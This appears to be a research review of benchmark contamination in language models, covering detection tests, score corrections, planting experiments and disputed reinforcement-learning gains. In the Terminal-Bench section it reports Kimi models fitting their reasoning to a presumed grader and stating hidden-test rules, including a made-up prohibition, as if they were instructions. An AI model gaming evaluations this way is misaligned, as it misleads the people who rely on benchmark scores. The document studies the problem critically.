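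WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. One sentence says that Sarah was a better surgeon than Maria, so someone always got the easier cases, and its twin replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that has one twin in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. The procedure flagged between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models, including the two with almost no matches on most other benchmarks. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of leakage. WinoGrande thus serves as an accidental control for how many matches the procedure can produce when questions are easy to derive from each other.

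ERNIE's results on HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K are hard to explain except by training on the test questions. According to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report on the model's release, Baidu took the published weights from the end of pretraining, before any later training stage. If so, the questions were in the pretraining data. OpenBookQA has been on the web for years, yet the other three models reproduced none of it, so ordinary web copies are probably not the whole explanation. Baidu's data differed in some way, perhaps by including a synthetic dataset or a collection of question files. The recitations don't show whether anyone at Baidu knew the questions were there.

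Low percentages are much less informative. Qin and colleagues note that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean. Each model could write up to 1,024 tokens for OpenBookQA, enough for about 15 further questions, but only 256 for MMLU, so the 6.9% for MMLU might have been higher with a longer limit.

The zeros for MATH-500 may have a similar cause. MATH-500 is a selection of problems from a larger set. A model that had memorized the larger set in its original order would mostly recite problems outside the selection, which would not count as matches. Given what Wu and colleagues found with Qwen, this test alone is not enough to conclude that nobody trains on MATH-500.

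### Whether the Anti-Hack score corrects the results

Qin and colleagues propose correcting benchmark scores by marking every leaked question as wrong while leaving the total number of questions unchanged. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

$$\text{Anti-Hack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{score}_i \times (1 - \text{leaked}_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, and leaked*ᵢ* is 1 if the model recited question *i* and 0 otherwise. Across the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. MiMo's fell from 80.01 to 75.03, while DeepSeek and Hy3 lost 1.5 and 1.3 points.

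The Anti-Hack score overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 problems, so 3.66 is the highest Anti-Hack score it could have received, however well it can program.

A simple check is to measure a model's accuracy on only the questions it never recited. This equals its Anti-Hack score divided by the share of questions that didn't leak. The table shows this calculation for ERNIE, with all figures in percent.

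| Benchmark | Leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on questions never recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.60 | 14.20 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.21 | 17.21 | about 86.5 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 59.15 | 32.81 | 50 |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it never recited as on the whole test. DeepSeek scored 95.80 without reciting any of the questions, so a good model doesn't need to have memorized them to do well. On GPQA-Main, by contrast, ERNIE answered about 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full test, so ERNIE's lead on this benchmark may well come from the leaked questions.

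The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84 and the other models averages between 78 and 80, so ERNIE would stay in first place. The reversal in the ranking therefore depends on giving no credit for leaked questions.

But 84 may be too high, because questions that a model never recited may also have leaked. If ERNIE trained on the whole HumanEval file, it trained on the other six problems too, so its perfect result on them is weak evidence that it could solve them without having seen them. The Anti-Hack score has the same weakness. It gives full credit for any leaked question that the model didn't recite, so it isn't a strict lower bound on what the model could do without contamination.

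HumanEval+ shows how much memorization can go undetected. It has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE recited the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%. Its Anti-Hack score was 78.66 on HumanEval+ and 3.66 on HumanEval, although it had memorized practically the same questions. When Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked if its text alone matched, the HumanEval+ score fell to 1.22.

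The false matches on WinoGrande also count as wrong answers. They lowered DeepSeek's score on that benchmark by about 10 points, which is a third of its total loss across the suite.

The Anti-Hack score is useful as a warning that a benchmark score comes largely from questions the model can recite. To compare what models can do, it would be better to report the share of leaked questions and the accuracy on the rest, and to test every model on the same questions, leaving out any that one of them recited.

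### Asking a model to fill in what is missing

Someone who can only query a chatbot can remove part of a test question and ask for the missing part. Reddy and Karmakar did this with their 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one version, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. In the other, they hid the longest word in the question.

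Wrong options work well here because knowing the subject doesn't tell you which wrong answers the examiners wrote. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases, matched at least half of its tokens in 45.8%, and supplied the hidden word in 47.4%. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if the model either matched at least half of the option or supplied the word. An average of 72.5% of questions met that criterion.

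This figure is almost certainly too high. It relies on a comparison with random guessing, which would score about 5% for half of an option and practically zero for the word. But language models don't guess at random. If three options are "increases", "decreases" and "stays the same", or three of the four combinations of two statements, the missing one is fairly easy to infer. Anyone who has studied genetics can complete "in Hardy-Weinberg" with "equilibrium". Measuring the real false-positive rate would require non-member controls, in this case new questions in the same style.

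DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, yet it matched half of the option in 76.6% of cases, far more than any other model. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special form of memorization that is spread across the model. A fault in how they collected or scored its replies seems more likely. In another of their experiments, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of MMLU questions correctly, which is very low for a strong reasoning model and close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If they scored its long reasoning as the answer, for example, that text could easily contain half the words of the hidden option without ever matching it exactly.

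As with book and Wikipedia passages, exact reproduction of long and unusual wrong options would be much better evidence.

### New questions and altered questions

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them than on the originals. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems that Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned in 2024 to imitate GSM8K. They matched the two sets on features such as how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

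The first version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reported that accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. The revised version lowered this figure to 8%. Some model families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and the models that gave GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). But many models, including most of the leading ones, did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K.

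The GSM1k results suggest that some models benefited from exposure to GSM8K, but even those models could solve most of the new problems. The results therefore don't prove that language models memorize their mathematics, though people sometimes cite them as proof. A small drop in score on GSM1k also doesn't prove that a model never trained on GSM8K. ERNIE recited 80% of GSM8K and still solved about 86.5% of the rest, so it might do quite well on GSM1k. New questions measure whether a score depends on having seen the test, but they can miss contamination that doesn't affect the score.

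A large drop can also occur without contamination if the new questions are harder. Matching the old and new questions on number of steps and human solve rate helps, but a new question can be as hard as an old one for people but harder for a model, for instance because its wording is less common.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones but has the same problem. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. They attribute the drop to familiarity with the original wording. But indirect descriptions also add a step, because the model has to work out who or what is being described. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written. Memorizing the original questions can't explain that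 rise, so either the rewording changed something else or the sample is too small to measure changes of this size.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) apply small changes of increasing strength to programming tasks and record the largest drop in performance from one level to the next. They acknowledge that a model with a large drop may have memorized the original task or may lack the knowledge to solve the changed version. The eight models they tested were less sensitive to changes in Defects4J than in other bug-fixing benchmarks, even though researchers often suspect that models have trained on this collection of real software bugs. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalizing.

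A small drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. A model that does badly on the original questions has little accuracy to lose. A model that has memorized a question very well may still give the memorized answer after the question is changed, as models do with altered brainteasers, and it will look robust if the changes don't affect the correct answer.

Comparing models can remove part of the ambiguity. Suppose a suspect model loses 15 points on the altered questions, and several models known never to have seen the originals lose 12. The alterations probably account for about 12 of the suspect model's lost points, leaving at most 3 for memorization, whereas testing only the suspect model would make all 15 look like memorization.

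MaxxBench is a modified version of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% and 68.0%. They suggest that both models may be overfitted to familiar tasks. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, explains that the makers of DeepSWE tried to limit contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never adding the solutions to the public software projects involved. The two models' scores also fell by similar amounts, 13.3 and 15.8 points. One would expect this if the modified tasks were harder for every model, but also if both developers had trained on similar tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing a model with no such training.

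### How post-training hides contamination

Post-training makes several of these tests less reliable, and most people use models that have been through it. A chat model learns to stop after its answer, so it won't normally recite the next question. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also change the probabilities that the ordering test and membership inference rely on.

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detection methods by deliberately training models on benchmark questions. Existing methods could detect questions in the fine-tuning data, but even a short round of reinforcement learning afterward removed much of the signal. When a model that was already good at reasoning was trained last on the test questions with worked solutions, most methods did little better than guessing.

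One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its successful reasoning on all sorts of problems. These methods look for unusual confidence on questions the model has trained on, so the test questions no longer stand out. This can happen without the developer intending it, since reinforcement learning after fine-tuning is now standard practice. Finding no sign of the test questions in a finished chat model is therefore weak evidence that its developer kept them out of the training data.

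Post-training can also leave traces. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer, and hidden tests check the results. In early November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

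Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment in two ways. In the first, each model worked on the tasks normally. In the second, they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing the instructions it had received. An automatic judge checked for hidden rules that were not in the instructions.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a hidden rule during normal work | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
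| Tasks with a hidden rule when listing instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row only about 2% of the time, and the gap in the second row is far too large to be chance. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the new behaviour most likely comes from the additional post-training, not from the pretraining data the two models share.

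Still, a model that states a hidden rule isn't always recalling it. In one task, K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and it listed the exact ranges for the four voices that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so a model could produce plausible ones without having seen the test. K3's 6 tasks out of 66 give some idea of how often a model guesses a hidden rule or the judge makes a mistake.

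Kimi models may also be unusually good at guessing a task's hidden rules. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, describes how K3 spent much of its reasoning on what a "grader" might want, even when there was no grader. If further training strengthened this habit, K3.1 Pro might infer more of the hidden rules from the task alone.

A model that was only guessing what the grader wanted should change its guess when the task's instructions contradict it, but K3.1 Pro didn't. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, it considered a further correction that it thought might be physically justified, then rejected it on the grounds that the instructions prohibited it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the model's answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. Training on the task or its tests explains this better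 than guessing does. The model may never have read the tests, since rewards for passing them could have taught it the same rule.

### Separating contamination from faulty tests

A model's score can also be misleading because the benchmark contains errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, found both errors and training data contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source software. The model receives a description of each bug and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks by running tests.

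OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix and so rejected other correct solutions.

These percentages apply only to problems that o3 often failed. Faulty problems are likely to be overrepresented among them, so the faulty share of the whole benchmark is probably below 59.4%. The 82 problems found to be faulty make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but OpenAI's audit didn't cover 362 of the 500 problems.

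Contamination normally raises scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. A model could therefore score modestly on SWE-bench Verified even if it had memorized many of the solutions.

Contamination can also help a model pass an unfair test. Suppose a problem description asks for a function that converts dates, but the test calls it by a name the description never mentions. A good programmer who chooses another name will fail, while a model that remembers the original fix will use the right name and pass. On problems like this, a high score is evidence of contamination more than of skill. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some of the problems, so some of those models may have passed unfair tests this way.

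OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. If no model could pass those tasks without having seen the tests, a model that solved all the others would score about 70%. A model could therefore score lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified without having memorized anything.

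## Measuring how much contamination changes a test score

ERNIE recited about 80% of GSM8K, but this doesn't reveal how much higher its GSM8K score is as a result. If it could have solved the problems anyway, training on them made little difference. The exposure effect is the change in a test score caused by having trained on the test material:

$$\text{exposure effect} = \text{score}_{\text{with}} - \text{score}_{\text{without}}$$

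Suppose a share *q* of the questions leaked, and training on them doesn't help with the others. The effect then depends only on the model's accuracy *a* on the leaked questions:

$$\text{exposure effect} = q \times (a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

If 100 of a test's 500 questions leaked, *q* is 0.2. Suppose a model now answers all 100 correctly. The leak raised its overall score by 2 percentage points if it would otherwise have solved 90 of them, but by 14 points if it would have solved only 30. A detection test could give the same result in both cases.

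To measure how much contamination changes a test score, researchers need to know how the model would have scored if the test questions hadn't leaked into its training data. They can't observe this in a finished model, so they either estimate it from questions that didn't leak or train their own models with and without the questions.

### Comparing flagged questions with the rest

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, took the first approach with four Llama 1 models, three Pythia models and 13 benchmarks. They searched both training corpora for runs of at least eight tokens from each question and flagged the questions with enough overlap. They then calculated what they call the estimated performance gain, which is the score on all questions minus the score on the unflagged ones. If a share *q* of the questions has a flag, this equals:

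$$S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{unflagged}} = q \times (S_{\text{flagged}} - S_{\text{unflagged}})$$

For example, if 60% of the questions are flagged and a model scores 80% on those and 55% on the rest, its overall score is 70% and the estimated gain is 15 points. The same calculation for ERNIE, treating the recited questions as flagged, gives a gain of about 5 points on GSM8K, 9 on GPQA-Main and none on HumanEval.

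The largest Llama model gained an estimated 25 points from contamination on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on three other benchmarks. The Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points on the benchmarks where they gained at all.

Overlap didn't always come with higher scores. In COPA and SIQA, two sets of common-sense questions, the search flagged up to about half the questions, but no model did measurably better on them. With the most lenient settings, up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming benchmarks overlapped with Pythia's training data, again without a measurable gain.

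Singh and colleagues used these differences to judge the overlap measures. They consider a measure good if it flags the questions that a model does better on. The best measure overall counted only the longest match for each question. Measures that add up all the matches can flag a question because it consists of common phrases from unrelated documents. For example, one GSM8K problem contains the phrase "a mosaic with chips of", which doesn't help a model find the answer. Stricter searches, which required longer runs or several occurrences in the corpus, missed many questions on which the models did better. Singh and colleagues think these misses are one reason developers have often reported that contamination hardly affects their models' scores.

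The estimated gain equals the exposure effect only if the flagged questions would have been as hard as the rest without exposure. They may well be easier, for instance because they cover popular subjects. The method also chooses the flagging threshold that gives the clearest gap between the two scores, so a measure that happened to flag easy questions would appear to detect contamination well. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their analysis as correlational. As with altered questions, one could partly check for this by testing whether a model that never trained on the flagged questions also does better on them.

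### Planting questions with their answers

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of contamination by inserting questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, with the correct answers, into ordinary web text. They divided the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks and inserted each group a different number of times, from 0 to 144. The model's score on the group that was never inserted shows how well it does without contamination.

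Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which under the Chinchilla scaling law gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. The last three columns show the exposure effect on the planted questions, in percentage points.

| Weights | Accuracy with no copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +50.8 |
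| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +43.3 |

A small amount of text had a large effect on accuracy. For the 774-million-weight model, one copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the training data, and four copies raised accuracy by 15.6 points. With 144 copies, all four models reached about 95% or 96%, so the larger models gained less only because they started from a higher score.

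The experiment also supports the assumption that training on leaked questions doesn't improve a model's score on the others. A heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on questions it had not trained on, and a clean model scored 41.9%. Bordt and colleagues first had to remove many near-duplicate questions, which they found in all of the benchmarks. If near-duplicates remain in a benchmark, one leaked question may raise the score on several.

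### How later training reduces the effect

Many recent models train on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per weight. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on more than ten times that amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies spread over the whole run no longer had a detectable effect.

To find out why, they planted the questions only in an early part of training and then continued training on fresh text. After a further five times the recommended amount of text, the model did no better on questions with 144 copies than on questions with none. When they instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but never disappeared. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on new text, not just on more training steps.

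Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the forgetting experiment in their larger model and also found substantial forgetting, but this time questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage. They suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly in difficulty, in which case the remaining gap isn't an effect of contamination.

Bordt and colleagues took a still larger model, a half-trained OLMo-7B, and added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to its training data. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After they continued with the normal training data for 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain was gone. The model no longer differed significantly from the original on two of the benchmarks, and it scored about 2 points higher on the other two. A 1-billion-weight OLMo model forgot at almost the same rate once they adjusted for size, so a model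 with six times as many weights needed about six times as much text to forget.

They could not run such experiments on the largest models, so they made a rough estimate from a training setting called weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The change that a batch of text makes to the weights at step *t*₁ therefore shrinks as well. By step *t*₂, this fraction of it remains:

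$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. In an invented example where their product is 0.00003 at every step, about 5% of the original change remains after 100,000 steps. In the paper's experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. If the same holds for large models, then by the end of training OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

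This is a heuristic, because early text also affects how the model learns from later text. The correlation test of Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that faint traces of early text can also remain, but they affect a test score only if they change the model's answers.

Forgetting therefore matters most for questions that leaked early in pretraining. Fine-tuning comes near the end of training, so a model has little further training in which to forget questions from that data. Bordt and colleagues also tested only exact copies of benchmark questions, and they warn that models may forget other material, such as random strings, at a different rate.

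### Memorizing whole solutions

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones, but many newer tests require it to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination in this second kind of test. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems, from which MATH-500 is selected.

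One study pretrained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test set, including the solutions. The copies replaced some of the web text, so adding them didn't change the total amount of training. The study trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, which separates the effects of different numbers of copies more cleanly than putting them all in one run. But with only one model per combination, the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

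The scores stayed close to those of the clean models with up to about 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. By contrast, four copies raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Bordt's 350-million-weight model by 11 points. A small increase in the probability of the right answer can change which option a model picks, but writing out a memorized solution requires the right token at nearly every step.

The figure of 100 copies doesn't carry over to larger models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's. Reaching 2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take more than 200,000 copies. A large model could probably memorize the solutions from a far smaller share, but these experiments can't show how much smaller.

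Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded some problems without changing the numbers, and in others kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answer. In both cases, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for models that had never trained on the test. The researchers conclude that the gains came from verbatim memorization, not better mathematical reasoning.

That is clearly right for these models, which could recite solutions but couldn't solve the changed problems. But the clean models also scored about zero, so there was no ability for the extra solutions to build on. A larger model that already solves some competition problems might learn something from 5,000 worked solutions, which this experiment could not have detected.

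### One copy and the loss

Although a single copy hardly changed the scores, it had a large effect on how well the models predicted the solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a formula for how the loss on the test set falls as the training computation *C* grows:

$$L(C) = E + C_0 \times C^{-\alpha}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Its estimated value for clean training data is 3.594. Almost all models that trained on even one copy had a lower loss than this, so by this measure one copy reduced the loss more than unlimited computation on clean text would.

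This result is less dramatic than it sounds. The estimate of *E* extrapolates from five small models, and the clean corpus was general educational web text. One copy of the test set teaches a model the format and notation of MATH solutions as well as the particular solutions. Adding an equal amount of MATH's separate training problems instead would show how much of the improvement comes from format alone. Much of it probably does, since fine-tuning the clean models on those training problems also lowered their loss on the test set.

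The same fine-tuning raised the test loss of models trained on more than 10 copies of the test. These models were forgetting the memorized solutions, although in most cases they also got better at predicting problems with changed numbers. A lower test score after further training can therefore mean that a model has forgotten memorized solutions rather than become worse at mathematics. Longer pretraining on fresh text similarly raised the test loss of heavily contaminated models, though it lowered that of clean ones.

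### Temperature and the length of the solution

Scores on written solutions also depend on how the tokens are chosen from the model's probabilities. The temperature τ controls this by changing each probability *p* in proportion to:

$$p^{1/\tau}$$

The program then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities. At temperatures near 0, it almost always takes the most probable token.

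Sampling temperature greatly affects recitation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each correct next token of a memorized solution. At temperature 0, it recites the solution perfectly, however long it is. At temperature 1, it recites 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time and 400 tokens only about 2% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of some heavily contaminated models by a factor of 40, but cut the scores of models trained on few copies of the test set by a factor of only about 2. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

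Real models don't give every token the same probability. In most of the models, the loss on the *t*-th token of a solution followed this formula:

$$L_t \approx E + A \times t^{-\alpha}$$

Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more of the solution as context. If *E* is above zero, each additional token lowers the probability of a perfect recitation by at least a fixed factor. With *E* at 0.01, the probability of reciting a 1,000-token solution is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If *E* is practically zero and α is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the probability levels off above zero even for very long solutions.

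Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that raising the sampling temperature could reveal contamination in models whose training data is unknown. However, their uncontaminated models had so little ability to begin with that their scores could hardly fall. A model that works out its answers may also make more mistakes at a high temperature, especially in long solutions. Before using the test, researchers would need to know how much the score of a capable, uncontaminated model drops as temperature rises.

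They also found that a widely used scoring program had been marking about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong. Contaminated models that recited those solutions perfectly would have lost points, making the measured effect of exposure too small. The program's developers fixed it in August 2025.

### Teaching larger models a private fact

*LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal questions by measuring every task both with and without exposure. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQLite. Each task depends on a value that the model can't work out. For example, a Python task might be to return all records above a threshold. The task gives 3, 5, 7 and 9 as possible thresholds, along with a made-up key, and a private list determines which threshold belongs to that key. Without the list, a model can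 only guess and will be right 25% of the time.

For each model and language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. One adapter learned the values for half of the tasks, and the other learned the values for the other half. Each value appeared in two formats, with 32 repetitions of each. Both adapters then attempted all the tasks, 16 times each. The effect is the average difference over the *n* tasks:

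$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f=1}^{n}\left(a_f^{\text{exposed}} - a_f^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

(This τ is not the temperature.) Since every task appears on both sides of the comparison, differences in difficulty cancel out. Comparing two adapters, rather than one adapter with the original model, also cancels out the general effect of fine-tuning.

The table shows accuracy on the original tasks and the effects in percentage points. "Reworded" means only the wording changed. "Renamed" means the names of the data fields changed as well.

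| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect when reworded | Effect when renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve effects are statistically significant but surprisingly small, given that each fact appeared 64 times in the fine-tuning data. If each answer was either recalled or guessed at random from the four options, Gemma recalled about 14% of the SQLite values and Mistral about 4%.

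The settings may be part of the reason. Divyansh Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength, and used a temperature of 1.8 for Gemma on SQLite and 0.7 elsewhere. He chose these settings before seeing the main results. Stronger adapters would probably have produced larger effects, so 3 to 11 points is not an estimate of what contamination typically adds to a score. The settings also differ between rows, which makes the rows hard to compare. And he trained only one adapter for each half, so we can't tell how much the effect would vary if he trained them again.

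### Why rewording removed one gain and not the other

Rewording wiped out the gains in the MATH experiment but hardly changed those in *LeakScale*. The main reason is probably that every version of a *LeakScale* task contained the same key and had the same correct value, so a model that had learned the link between them could use it whatever the rest of the task looked like. The MATH models, by contrast, had learned long solutions that followed particular problem texts, and changing the text removed the prompt that led to the solution. Where the numbers changed too, reciting the old solution would have given the wrong answer.

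The models also differed in size. Mistral is about 20 times as large as the largest MATH model, and Gemma about 90 times, and both could already understand a reworded task. The MATH models didn't benefit from reworded problems, perhaps because they were too small to recognise them as the same problems. Larger models can benefit from material that doesn't match the test exactly. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on rephrased versions of the benchmark's questions.

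A third difference is the length of the answer. Choosing one of four values requires only a small shift in probability, whereas writing a solution requires hundreds of correct tokens. *LeakScale* also taught its facts by fine-tuning at the end of training, so the models had no later training in which to forget them.

The two results are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that a steady score on reworded questions is especially weak evidence against contamination when the model is large or the answers are short.

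### The disputed gains on MATH-500

In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning could make Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 with random rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

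Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something the model had already learned, which training made it use more often. Researchers disagree about whether this was memorized solutions or a general method.

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards improved the scores of Qwen2.5 models because the models had memorized solutions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards led to stable improvement. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen2.5 models were released.

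Others think the training brought out a useful way of working. Qwen models often reason by writing code, and the training algorithm may reinforce whatever a model already tends to do through clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that the model's prior capability matters instead, since some models from other families improved too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives some support to the idea of hidden ability. It used random rewards to train an OLMo 2 model on meaningless strings of tokens instead of problems, so no real problem in the prompts could have triggered a memorized solution. The results depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

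*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to the charge of contamination by stating that its reinforcement learning data is not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This does not address the main concern, that the test problems were in the pretraining data. If they were, reinforcement learning on entirely clean problems could still make the model more likely to recite solutions.

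There is strong evidence that Qwen trained on MATH-500 problems, but weaker evidence that this explains the 21.4-point gain. AIME problems are much harder than most MATH-500 problems, so a model might fail to improve on them simply because they are too hard for it. Part of the gain may also come from too low a starting score, since Wu and colleagues found that the prompt format alone can greatly reduce a Qwen base model's accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as unresolved, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

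Researchers could divide MATH-500 into problems that Qwen can complete from their openings and problems of similar difficulty that it can't, then compare the gains from random rewards. If nearly all of the gain came from the first group, recall would be the better explanation. Measuring the exposure effect would still require comparing Qwen with a version that had never trained on MATH-500. The 21.4-point gain is the difference between Qwen's scores before and after reinforcement learning, and any contamination in its pretraining could have raised both.

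### When a measured effect applies to another model

Suppose a study finds that training on leaked questions raises accuracy on them by 15 points, and 20% of a benchmark leaked into the training data of another model. The simplest estimate is that the leak raised that model's score by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. This is reasonable only if the two cases are alike in several respects:

- The training data contained the same kind of material, such as questions with answers or complete solutions.
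- The material made up a similar share of the data and came at a similar point in training.
- The models have a similar size and had a similar amount of training afterwards, including post-training.
- The tests use the same type of answer, scoring and temperature.
- The models would have had similar accuracy on the leaked questions without the leak.

For a closed-data model, outsiders can check the scoring and sometimes the size, but rarely the rest. A larger model tends to gain more from the same number of copies of the test data, and a longer training run tends to reduce the gain. Nobody has measured how these two effects combine in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so outsiders can't assume they cancel out.

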